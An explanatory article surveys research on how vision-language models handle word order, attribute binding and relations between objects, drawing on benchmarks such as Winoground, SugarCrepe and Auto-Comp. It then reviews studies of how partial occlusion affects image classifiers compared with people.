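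For a picture of an equestrian statue, most of the competing captions will be about something else, such as pizza or sunsets, so the words "statue" and "horse" are enough to find the right one. Even a batch of 90,000, the size used for one of the models that Tran and Rossetto tested, will rarely contain a caption with the same words in a different order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore argue that a model can do well in contrastive training while treating a caption as a "bag of words", an unordered collection.

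A small example shows the consequence. Suppose that a model represents each word by three numbers and a caption by the sum of its words:

man = (3, 0, 1), on = (0, 0, 1), horse = (0, 3, 1), bicycle = (0, −1, 2).

A photograph of a man on a horse might have the embedding (2, 3, 1). We can compare it with a caption's embedding by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

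| Caption | Sum of its words | Similarity to the photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man on horse | (3, 3, 3) | 2×3 + 3×3 + 1×3 = 18 |
| horse on man | (3, 3, 3) | 2×3 + 3×3 + 1×3 = 18 |
| man on bicycle | (3, −1, 4) | 2×3 − 3×1 + 1×4 = 7 |

The model rejects the bicycle easily but can't separate the other two captions, whatever numbers represent the photograph. The same goes for "a statue of a man on a horse" and "a man on a statue of a horse", which contain the same eight words. To tell them apart, the embedding has to depend on each word's role as well as its presence. CLIP's text encoder, the network that turns captions into embeddings, receives the words in order, so it could learn this if training rewards it.

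Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words in the captions of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For each of 5,000 test images, a model had to find a matching caption among all the captions in the test set. The table shows the share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first.

| Model | Original captions | Nouns and adjectives shuffled | All words shuffled |
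| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 42.0% | 34.1% |
| BLIP | 81.4% | 71.0% | 69.0% |
| X-VLM | 79.1% | 65.5% | 63.3% |

The paper calls such losses marginal, but CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers, which is more than marginal. Part of that loss may come from the broken grammar, because CLIP lost only half as much when the nouns and adjectives changed places. Even with no usable word order, though, all three models did far better than guessing, which would succeed about once in 5,000 tries. Most retrieval of this kind doesn't depend on relations, so a good retrieval score is weak evidence that a model can interpret them.

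If the lack of reward is the cause, adding one should help. The team trained CLIP further on COCO, adding very similar images and captions with swapped words to each batch. They then tested it on pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Average accuracy across the relations in the test rose from 59% to 80%. The same extra training without the added images and captions raised it to only 64%.

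This supports their argument, but the improvement was uneven. Accuracy on "to the left of" and "to the right of" stayed at 50%, which is chance. A model can also learn that grass doesn't eat horses and reject the second caption without using the picture. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found studies had overstated the gains from this type of training, because their tests didn't include rewordings that keep the meaning.

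Tran and Rossetto found similar behaviour in 2025 with 190 video-search queries and about a million video frames. Cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking of the frames more than shuffling its words did. They interpreted this as bag-of-words behaviour. Yet adding a full stop also changed the ranking, so the models were sensitive to some details of the text that don't affect its meaning.

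### A bronze horse has two correct descriptions

ImageNet's builders told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), so classifiers trained on ImageNet were trained on few depictions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including sculptures, toys, paintings, tattoos and origami. In 2021, *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* reported that an ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 36.1% on it. The small losses of EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 on the depictions in ImageNet's validation set suggest that newer models recognise the subject of a depiction much more often.

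ImageNet-R, however, counts an answer as correct if it names the subject, so a model that mistook every sculpture for a living animal could get a perfect score. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests whether models can distinguish real things from lookalikes, using about 500 pictures of the former and 700 of the latter in 16 categories, including horses. The lookalikes include statues, toys, drawings and chance resemblances, such as a face in a rock.

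They gave CLIP two captions for each category, for example "a photo of a real horse" and "an image of an object that looks like a horse", and took the one more similar to the picture as its answer. Accuracy was 81% with the best pair of captions and 58% with the worst. Always answering "lookalike" would also be right 58% of the time, because 58% of the pictures are lookalikes.

Cohen and colleagues then dropped the captions and used only the image embeddings. For each category, they subtracted the average embedding of the real things from the average embedding of the lookalikes. They averaged these differences over 15 categories to get a direction from "real" to "lookalike", then used it to sort the pictures in the remaining category. This raised accuracy to 88%. A direction learned from cats, cars and spiders can therefore help separate toy horses from living ones, so CLIP's embeddings contain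 information that the captions didn't capture.

The 88% is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of several thresholds. It also combines statues with drawings, which are probably easier to spot. The model was an early, small version of CLIP, so newer versions may do better.

### Information lost between image and text

Something similar happens with binding. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes of two coloured objects, such as an orange cube and a blue sphere. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of scenes with simple shapes, and 50% or 51% of the time on two sets with animals, all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

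The team then examined the image and text embeddings separately. For each type of object, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding, to predict the object's colour. They tested the probes on combinations of colour and object that were not in the training data. On CLEVR, the probes predicted the right colour for 96% of the image embeddings and 100% of the text embeddings.

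The baseline should be higher than the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours, because a probe can narrow the choice to two if the model encodes both colours without linking them to objects. Koishigarina and colleagues trained networks to encode colours this way, and probes on the networks' embeddings scored 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP scored well above both, so its embeddings do contain information about which colour belongs to which object. As scenes gained more objects, though, the accuracy of the image probes gradually fell to around 60%.

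If both embeddings contain the information, the problem must be in how they are compared. The image and text embeddings may encode the pairing of "orange" with "cube" differently, so their similarity score wouldn't reflect it. The team left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform its text embeddings before the comparison. On new CLEVR combinations, accuracy in choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95%.

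The repair worked less well on real photographs. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, which are wrong but fluent and sensible, the matrix raised CLIP's accuracy from 62% to 74%, but accuracy on ordinary single-object classification fell slightly. The probes tested attributes such as colour, so they don't show that CLIP's image embedding records who is riding whom.

There is also a theoretical argument that no repair of this type can be complete. Tran and Rossetto cite a result that one shared embedding space can't faithfully represent more than one of four things: basic descriptions, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. If that applies to models in practice, improving binding would make a model worse at something else. The small drop in single-object classification performance is consistent with this, but it could just as well be a side effect of how the team trained the matrix.

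### Weak parts or weak combination?

A model might fail on "a bronze man on a bronze horse" because it can't combine the parts, or because it doesn't reliably recognise one of them. Gandhi and colleagues designed a test called COMPASS to separate these two causes. They generated captions from the annotations of 5,000 Visual Genome images, then made several wrong versions of each caption, replacing one element in each version. For example, "a dark brown sofa in the living room" might become "a dark brown chair in the living room".

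In the composed test, the model has to rank the full caption above all of its wrong versions. In the decomposed test, it gets a short caption for each element, such as "There is a sofa in the image", paired with a wrong version that makes the same replacement. It passes only if it gets every short caption right. The gap between the two pass rates shows how much performance drops when the model has to handle all the elements in one caption. The table gives this gap in percentage points for five of the seven models.

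| Model | Objects and attributes | Objects and relations | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| PE-CLIP | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 11.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| CE-CLIP | −20.3 | −5.0 | −5.7 |

Models usually do worse on full captions than on their parts. The drop is often small, but it varies too much between types of caption for a single figure per model to describe it. CE-CLIP, which was specially trained on wrong captions, did better on full captions than on their parts.

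Models recognized individual objects, attributes and relations less accurately as captions grew. In captions with all three, each extra attribute lowered a model's accuracy on attributes by 2.6 to 4.1 points, and each extra relation lowered its accuracy on relations by 1.7 to 7.1 points. Extra objects similarly lowered accuracy on objects. Adding elements of a different kind often helped a little, although extra relations tended to lower accuracy on attributes. CE-CLIP showed the same decline, so its training had improved its handling of full captions without making it reliable on individual elements.

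COMPASS doesn't test whether a model can tell a man on a horse from a horse on a man. Its replacements are always things that the image's annotations don't mention, so a wrong caption might put the man on a camel. Even the model that adds up word vectors could pass such a test, because "camel" changes the sum. A model with a small gap, like PE-CLIP's, could therefore still be completely unable to tell who is riding. A test for that must use the same words to describe two different scenes, as the benchmark Winoground does.

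## How well do current models read relations between objects?

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang et al., 2022) is the best-known test of whether a model can recognize how objects in an image relate to each other. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", and each caption fits only one of the images.

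For each item, the model computes a similarity for all four image-caption pairs. An item passes the text score if each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other caption, and the image score if each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other image. It passes the group score only if it passes both, which requires each correct pair to have a higher similarity than either wrong pair.

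A model that scored the four combinations at random would pass the group score one time in six, because the two correct combinations take the top two places in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

Thrush and colleagues also tested people by showing crowd workers one image with one caption and asking whether the two matched. At least ten workers judged each image-caption pair, and the share who answered yes served as its similarity score. People's group score by this method was 85.5%.

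### Scores from 2022 to 2026

None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested in 2022, including CLIP, did much better than chance. Later work covers newer models. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2025) tested contrastive models. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, and *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) tested several openly available models.

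A multimodal language model has no built-in similarity score, so researchers have to derive one. Zhu and colleagues asked the model whether the image shows what the caption describes and took the probability of "yes" as the similarity.

| | Kind | Group score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | contrastive | 8.75% | Miranda and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | contrastive | 13.25% | Miranda and colleagues |
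| Random numbers | | 16.7% | |
| BLIP | processes image and caption together | 20.0% | Bhattacharya |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | language model | 27.5% | Bhattacharya |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | language model | 62.8% | Bhattacharya |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 69.75% | Zhu and colleagues |
| People | | 85.5% | Thrush and colleagues |

Contrastive models have barely improved on this test, while language models, which once scored slightly above chance, have closed most of the gap to the human score. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and Qwen3-VL-8B is a small model, so the best systems of late 2026 may well do better. Zhu and colleagues wanted to include GPT-5, but OpenAI was not making its answer probabilities available in September 2025.

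Bhattacharya gives chance performance as 6.3%, which would put CLIP above chance. The calculation multiplies the probability of passing the text score (1/4) by the probability of passing the image score (1/4), but the two aren't independent because both scores use the same four numbers.

CLIP passed the text score on 31.25% of items, which is above chance, but the image score on only 11%, which is below chance. If CLIP gives the two captions nearly the same embedding, whichever image is more similar to one caption will usually be more similar to the other too. CLIP then picks the same image for both captions and fails the item. Random scores don't systematically favor the same image for both captions, so they fail less often.

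Qwen3-VL's answers depend on who does what to whom. When Bhattacharya swapped the subject and object within each caption but kept the answer key, Qwen3-VL's group score fell from 62.8% to 43.0%, while CLIP's fell from 9.0% to 7.5%. Bhattacharya interprets this as partial sensitivity to roles. But only 141 of the 400 items differ by a swap of objects, so even a model that read every caption perfectly might keep part of its score.

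### A more forgiving measure

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score makes models look worse than they are. Suppose a model gives these similarities (invented figures):

| | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a mug in grass | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Photograph of grass in a mug | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The item fails the group score, because the first photograph is more similar to the wrong caption (0.33) than to its own (0.31). But there are only two ways to give each photograph a different caption, and the model's numbers favour the right one:

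correct pairing: 0.31 + 0.30 = 0.61

wrong pairing: 0.33 + 0.20 = 0.53.

Zhu and colleagues' matching score counts an item as correct if the correct pairing has the higher sum.

A general preference for one image or one caption doesn't affect this measure. In the example, the first photograph has a higher similarity to both captions than the second does. Subtracting 0.05 from the first photograph's row to correct for this, and 0.05 from the second caption's column, gives 0.26 and 0.23 in the first row and 0.20 and 0.25 in the second. The item now passes the group score, but the matching score doesn't change because both pairings lost 0.10.

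The change of measure makes a large difference:

| Model | Group score | Matching score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.0% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% |

Much of the increase comes from the higher chance level, because random scoring would pick the correct pairing half of the time. SigLIP-B16's 67% is 17 points above chance, so it has learned a little about word order that the group score doesn't capture. CLIP-B16 is only 10 points above chance.

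Zhu and colleagues also use the pairings to train the model further, a method they call test-time matching. The model first picks a pairing for every item in the test. It is then trained only on the pairings that beat the alternative by a wide margin, which are the most likely to be correct, as if they were the right answers. The process repeats with a smaller required margin, so that later rounds cover nearly the whole test. This raised SigLIP-B16's matching score on Winoground from 67.0% to 72.5%. It also helped on WhatsUp, a test with four captions for each image, where the two measures coincide, so the improvement doesn't depend on using the more forgiving measure.

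The method doesn't need the correct answers, but it trains the model on the test images. Zhu and colleagues also sometimes changed their usual thresholds because other values gave better results, which they could only know by checking the answers. The gains on new images might be smaller.

### Does GPT-4.1 read relations better than people?

Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first Winoground result to surpass estimated human performance. But they compare a matching score with the human figure of 85.5%, which is a group score. Any item that passes under group scoring also passes under matching, so people would get at least 85.5% on matching, and probably more.

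How much more depends on the 14.5% of items that people failed. Among items that fail the group score, random numbers still favour the correct pairing two times in five:

(1/2 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) = 2/5.

If people's votes on those items were no better than random, their matching score would be 85.5% + 0.4 × 14.5% = 91.3%, the same as GPT-4.1's. People score higher than GPT-4.1 if their votes are at all better than random, unless the answer key is wrong for many of these items.

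The same calculation does show that the group score underrates GPT-4.1. The model failed 30.25% of the items under the group score, but the matching score counts about 70% of those as correct, well above the 40% expected from random numbers.

Zhu and colleagues point out that training a model on the pairings it picked until it passes can turn a matching score into a group score. The comparison with crowd workers is still unfair, because the pairing step uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image. The workers saw one combination at a time, so they couldn't use this fact. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) note in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that some items can only be solved by comparing both images and both captions, so even a perfect worker could have failed them.

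Most uses of a classifier don't offer this help either, since someone who uploads one photograph of a statue has no second photograph to pair with the wrong caption. Zhu and colleagues also tested SigLIP-B16 without the groups of two, by having it pair all 800 images with all 800 captions at once. It found the right caption for 44.38% of the images. That is far above chance, but the method still assumes that every caption belongs to exactly one image.

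### Items that test other skills

Diwan and colleagues reviewed all 400 items and concluded that only 171 directly test whether a model can combine words correctly. They tagged the others with one or more of six problems. In some items, rearranging the words changes what they refer to, as when the "split" in "banana split" takes on another meaning. Some items depend on objects that are small, blurred or in the background. Others have strange images, awkward wording ("the water rests below the sail") or captions that could fit both images. Others need outside knowledge, such as the French words for hot and cold. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites their finding that 19.5% of items involve complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual text.

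Contrastive models score low even on items without these problems. On the 171 unproblematic items, Miranda and colleagues found group scores of 9.4% for CLIP and 15.2% for SigLIP 2 Giant, hardly higher than on the full set. The problems could matter more for GPT-4.1. If it fails mostly on items with blurred objects or ambiguous captions, its score of 69.75% is a poor measure of how well it reads relations.

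Diwan and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could find the right caption for an image among all 800 in Winoground. The right caption was among its top two for only 47.9% of the images. A model can succeed at this test without understanding word order, since it can return both captions of an item. CLIP evidently has trouble with many Winoground images even when it doesn't need to tell relations apart.

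### Finding the wrong caption without the image

Many other tests of relations use a single image with one correct caption and one or more wrong ones. The wrong captions often come from a rule, such as swapping two nouns. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models with no access to the image outscored the best image-text models on such tests by rejecting implausible or badly written captions.

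Hsieh and colleagues built the SugarCrepe test by having language models write fluent, sensible wrong captions, then filtering the items to remove the remaining biases. They retested models that earlier work had trained to handle relations and found that the reported improvements had been hugely overestimated.

*Long Story Short* (Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) reports that DAC, a version of CLIP trained on wrong captions, scored about 95% on the word-order part of ARO, the test that Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced. On SugarCrepe++, a harder successor to SugarCrepe that also includes rewordings of the correct caption, DAC scored 44.0%, while the original CLIP scored 53.3%. DAC had learned to recognise ARO's wrong captions, but this did not help it with better-written ones.

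Winoground avoids this fault because each caption is correct for only one of the two images in its item. A model that ignores the images gives a caption the same score for both, so it can't pass any item.

### Colours and positions in generated scenes

Winoground's 400 items are too few and too varied to show which relations are hard. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) uses a much larger set of generated images to test whether models can match colours to objects ("a red chair and a blue lamp") and read the positions "over", "under", "to the left of" and "to the right of". An image generator drew each scene, and other models checked that it showed the right objects in the right colours or positions. About 175,000 images passed.

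In the swap test, the wrong captions exchange the colours or the objects. The all-combinations test adds captions that repeat an object or a colour, such as "a red chair and a red lamp". The table gives accuracy for objects on a plain white background. SigLIP 2 Giant was among the best of the 20 contrastive models tested.

| Test | Chance | SigLIP 2 Giant | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-14B | People |
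| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours of two objects, swap | 50% | 74.0% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 97.5% |
| Colours of three objects, swap | 16.7% | 18.8% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 97.0% |
| Positions of two objects, swap | 50% | 57.4% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 97.5% |
| Positions of three objects, swap | 16.7% | 20.8% | 55.4% | 51.5% | 95.5% |
| Colours of two objects, all combinations | 6.3% | 54.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% | 97.5% |

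SigLIP 2 Giant matches two colours to the right objects fairly often, but with three objects its accuracy is close to chance. The two language models do far better. They are weakest at judging the positions of three objects, which they get wrong nearly half of the time and people almost never do. Both are fairly small models from 2025, so larger ones may have closed some of the gap with people.

Sbrolli and colleagues emphasize the low scores on the all-combinations test, which they see as a flaw beyond simple swaps. Models can't score higher on this test than on the swap test, because it includes the swapped captions and 14 others. But people do equally well on both tests, so the extra captions do reveal a weakness in the models. With three objects there are 729 captions, and InternVL3 picked the right one 39.8% of the time. People scored 96% on a version limited to 50 captions, so the two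 figures aren't comparable.

Some scenes had both a plain version and a realistic one with a full background and a more natural caption. With two objects, SigLIP 2 Giant's accuracy on positions rose from 61.4% in the plain version to 75.2% in the realistic one. Its accuracy on colours fell from 72.1% to 69.0% in the swap test, and from 52.3% to 41.8% in the all-combinations test. Sbrolli and colleagues suggest that a realistic setting gives clues to the layout but also adds colours that the model can confuse with those of the objects.

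The automatic checks may favour language models. One such model, Gemma 3, judged whether the colours and positions were right, so the test excludes images that Gemma 3 misread. Similar models probably find the remaining images easier than a random sample. Wrong labels are a smaller worry, because human judges agreed with the automatic checks at least 94% of the time.

### Training on harder captions

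The most common remedy is to train contrastive models on wrong captions that closely resemble the right ones, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did. Their model, NegCLIP, performs better than DAC. Salazar and colleagues found that it scored 63.7% on SugarCrepe++, ten points above the original CLIP. However, it did no better than CLIP on Winoground.

Auto-Comp reports a similar result for TripletCLIP, which trains on wrong images as well as wrong captions. TripletCLIP scored 64.2% on swapped colours with two objects, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary CLIP model of the same size. On all combinations, the score only rose from 34.3% to 37.5%, so the training mostly helps with the kind of mistake it includes.

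Training on better captions may work about as well as training with deliberately wrong ones. Salazar and colleagues trained CLIP on long, detailed captions with no wrong ones added, and it reached 61.8% on SugarCrepe++. They think DAC did badly partly because a language model wrote its training captions without seeing the images, and partly because its training adjusted only a small share of the model's weights.

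### Comparing parts of the image

Miranda and colleagues left the models unchanged and altered how they compare an image with a caption. The method works in four steps:

1. Cut the image into up to 270 overlapping crops of different sizes.
2. Split the caption into segments. For example, "a black cat and a white dog" gives "black cat", "white dog" and the full caption.
3. Find the crop that is most similar to each segment.
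4. Average these similarities.

If the picture shows a white cat and a black dog, no crop will fit "black cat" well, and the average drops. The model no longer has to bind colours to objects, because a crop of only the cat contains only the cat's colour.

On generated scenes of simple shapes, using crops of individual objects raised SigLIP 2 Giant's group score from 6.0% to 95.7% for swapped colours and from 2.3% to 91.7% for swapped materials. For swapped sizes, the score reached only 20.2%. A crop of a single cube is enlarged to the model's input size, so it no longer shows whether the cube was large or small.

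On Winoground, adding crops of individual objects raised SigLIP 2 Giant's score only from 13.25% to 14.75% and lowered CLIP's. Many Winoground captions, such as "a snake eats a bird", contain no attributes for the crops to separate, and the crop of each animal looks much the same whichever is eating the other. Crops could therefore help a model tell a bronze horse with a living rider from a living horse with a bronze rider, but not a man on a horse from a horse on a man. They also increased the time needed to run SigLIP 2 Giant on Winoground and one other test from 35 seconds to two hours.

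### Does reasoning help?

Language models have brought by far the largest improvement, but it isn't clear why. They process the image and the caption together, which contrastive models don't, so they can relate individual words to parts of the image. That can't be the whole explanation, because several of the models that failed in 2022 also processed images and captions together. Today's language models are also much larger and have had far more training, which may explain some of the improvement.

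Some researchers have tried to improve the scores further by having the model reason in steps. Bhattacharya used a program to break each caption into relations such as "man, on, horse". Qwen3-VL first picked out the relations it detected in the image, then used only those to decide whether the caption matched. Its group score rose from 62.8% to 66.0%, a gain of 13 items out of 400, which could partly be chance. Giving LLaVA the full list of relations lowered its score from 27.5% to 20.3%.

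*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts on 200 Winoground items. The model had to explain its choice before answering under one prompt and answer first under the other. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Explanation first | Answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
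| Pick the image for caption 1 | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Pick the image for caption 2 | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Pick the caption for image 1 | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| Pick the caption for image 2 | 74.0% | 87.0% |

The correct image was always the first one for caption 1 and the second one for caption 2. Qwen tended to choose the second image when it answered before explaining, and the first image when it explained before answering. Its accuracy averaged over the four tasks was 71% with the explanation first and 72% with the answer first, so explaining first changed many of its answers without making them more accurate overall. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the first image almost every time with either prompt. Both models are small, and the prompts asked for only a short explanation, so larger models that reason at length may benefit more.

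## How much does hiding part of an object hurt recognition, and why?

The effect of an occlusion depends on which part of the object is hidden and what hides it, as well as how much is covered. In the second photograph of the equestrian statue, a hedge hid the horse's legs and most of its body. A hedge in front of the head might do more harm while covering fewer pixels. A plain board of the same size would hide just as much of the horse without adding leaves for the classifier to respond to.

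### Lost evidence and misleading evidence

An occluder hides evidence for the right label, and its own appearance adds evidence for other labels. Suppose, using invented figures, that a network adds up evidence from ten equal parts of a horse. Each part adds 1.0 to the logit for "horse" and 0.4 to the logit for "cow", because the two animals look somewhat alike. Now suppose that either a blank board or a cart hides six parts, and that each visible part of the cart adds 1.0 to the logit for "cart".

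| | "horse" | "cow" | "cart" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing hidden | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Six parts behind a board | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Six parts behind a cart | 4.0 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

When the board hides part of the horse, the classifier still ranks "horse" first, although its lead over "cow" shrinks from 6.0 to 2.4. When the cart hides exactly as much of the horse, the classifier's answer changes.

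In real objects, the evidence is spread less evenly. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) uses one network's internal weights to estimate which pixels matter most, and notes that a tenth of an image can hold half the information about the foreground.

Misleading evidence explains why a detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra" until Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked everything around the cat. It may also explain why, in *ImageNet-X*, occlusion hurt the transformer but cutting off part of an object at the edge of the frame did little harm. The edge removes part of the object without putting anything in its place.

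In a convolutional network, the damage from an occluder spreads beyond the area it covers. Each layer typically computes a value from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood in the previous layer, so after n layers a value depends on a square of the image 2n + 1 pixels wide. After ten layers the square is 21 pixels wide, and a post 20 pixels wide affects values across a strip 40 pixels wide. Networks such as ResNet-50 also shrink the grid between layers, which makes the squares grow much faster. The embedding averages the last layer's values, most of which depend partly on the occluder.

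Training on ImageNet does little to prepare a network for occlusion, which is uncommon in its images. Adding photographs of occluded objects can't cover every case, because the number of ways to hide one object grows exponentially with the number of possible occluders and positions (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019, *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*).

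### Blacking out half of a photograph

Naseer and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 squares and blacked out some of the squares at random. With half of the squares black, a small vision transformer called DeiT-S got 70% of the photographs right. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, got 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 labels. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, got 37% right with 90% of the squares black.

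The team also measured how much blacking out squares of the image changed each network's embedding. With half the squares black, the correlation with the original embedding was 0.77 for DeiT-B and only 0.13 for ResNet-50. A transformer combines information from the whole image too, but it uses the image itself to calculate how much weight each patch gets. In DeiT-B's later layers, most of the weight went to the visible patches.

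*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) found that the black squares themselves skewed ResNet-50's answers. As the team blacked out more of each photograph, the answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the team started with the least relevant squares. Lost evidence can hardly explain ResNet-50's score, because half the squares were still visible and BagNet recognised most photographs from patches about as small as these squares.

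Jain and colleagues removed patches from a transformer's input, which is possible because a transformer can process any set of patches as long as each comes with its position. The transformer then mostly kept its answer or switched to a related one. A convolutional network needs a complete grid, so the gaps have to be filled with something. Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out made its answers much more stable. Much of the original collapse therefore came from unfamiliar black squares, and the 0.1% figure is weak evidence of how well ResNet-50 recognizes an object partly hidden by a hedge.

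### People and networks on the same pictures

Zhu and colleagues tested people and networks on 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, each with two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted over the vehicle. In 77% of the pictures, these objects hid between 60% and 80% of the vehicle. A box marked the object to be identified, and 25 people typed its name with no time limit. The networks had trained on vehicles in full view.

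| | Nothing hidden | Heavily occluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |

The comparison is biased in people's favor. They didn't know there were only five categories, and the team dropped 5,359 of their 24,700 usable answers because those answers fitted none of the categories or more than one. If all the dropped answers counted as errors, people would score about 73%, still ten percentage points above VGG-16, which had to choose one of the five labels for every picture.

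These networks were already old in 2019. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested newer ones on real occlusions, using objects from 23 classes, including parrot, tiger and zebra, cropped from videos. They trained 14 versions of seven models on objects in full view. Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a set of 552, and the team excluded the results of the two who did worst. The table shows results for the best version of each model.

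| | Nothing hidden | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin (transformer) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

Heavy occlusion lowered people's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, Swin's by 16.8 and ResNet-50's by 17.4. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the picture no longer contains the hidden information, and people's loss is a rough guide to how much. By that measure, most of Swin's loss is unavoidable. On the 184 heavily occluded pictures, Swin's accuracy was 2.8 points below people's, a difference of about five pictures.

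The models ranked similarly at every level of occlusion, so a model's accuracy on unobstructed pictures predicted its accuracy on occluded ones well. When half of an animal was hidden, the transformers did better than ResNet-50 mainly because they were also more accurate when the whole animal was visible.

People may have done worse here than in the vehicle test because the classes are harder to tell apart. For instance, "bird", "parrot" and "poultry" are separate labels. But these similar labels don't seem to have hidden a larger gap between people and machines, because the gap stayed about the same when Kassaw and colleagues merged them into broader groups.

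The 552 pictures leave out small and blurred objects. On the full test set, which includes them, Swin got only 59.7% of heavily occluded objects right. People didn't take that test, so the gap between people and Swin could be larger there.

### Why blank masks are a poor substitute

Kassaw and colleagues also covered fully visible objects with artificial occluders. The table shows the accuracy of the basic version of each model on the full test set when more than half of the object is hidden.

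| Occluder | ResNet-50 | ViT | DeiT-B | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.3% | 80.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |
| Real occlusion | 46.8% | 47.7% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| Black boxes | 54.0% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Boxes with zebra print | 40.5% | 15.6% | 35.9% | 76.2% |
| Pasted objects | 41.3% | 35.4% | 73.1% | 69.8% |

A test with black boxes would make DeiT-B and Swin look much better at handling occlusion than they are, and make ViT look much worse. ViT and DeiT-B have nearly the same design but were trained differently, so a transformer design alone doesn't make a network good at ignoring blank areas.

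Black boxes can understate how much occlusion hurts recognition, because they contain little evidence for any other label. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a cat in front of a car, where the parts of the network that respond to fur will react to the cat but not to a plain mask. When the animals were covered with pasted objects instead of black boxes, accuracy fell by a further 12.7 points for ResNet-50 and 8.7 for Swin, but only 1.7 for DeiT-B. These differences roughly measure the effect of misleading evidence, since the underlying pictures were the same.

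The zebra print is a harsher test because "zebra" is one of the 23 labels. DeiT-B was less than half as accurate with it as with black boxes, presumably because the network often predicted "zebra".

Real occlusion still hurt DeiT-B and Swin far more than pasted objects did. Part of that difference may be due to something other than the occluders. The artificial occluders covered animals that had been in plain view, whereas an animal behind something in a real scene is often also farther away or part of a crowd. The best version of Swin scored 77.2% under real occlusion on the pictures chosen for human viewers, which excluded small and blurred objects, close to the 78.9% it scored with black boxes on the full set.

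Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occlusion is good enough for ranking models, because the order changes little from one occluder to another. This doesn't mean that it correctly measures the damage. Even the ranking is unreliable for ViT, which came eighth of 14 under light real occlusion but last with every artificial occluder.

### Fences and colours

Two occluders can hide the same share of an object but differ in how finely they divide it. Kassaw and colleagues compared solid grey boxes with grids of grey lines, which resemble a fence. Swin nearly matched people when boxes hid much of the object, but fell clearly behind with grids. At the highest occlusion level, where 70% to 90% of the object was hidden, the gap between Swin and people was about nine points wider for grids than for boxes. Only five people took part, each labelling 50 pictures.

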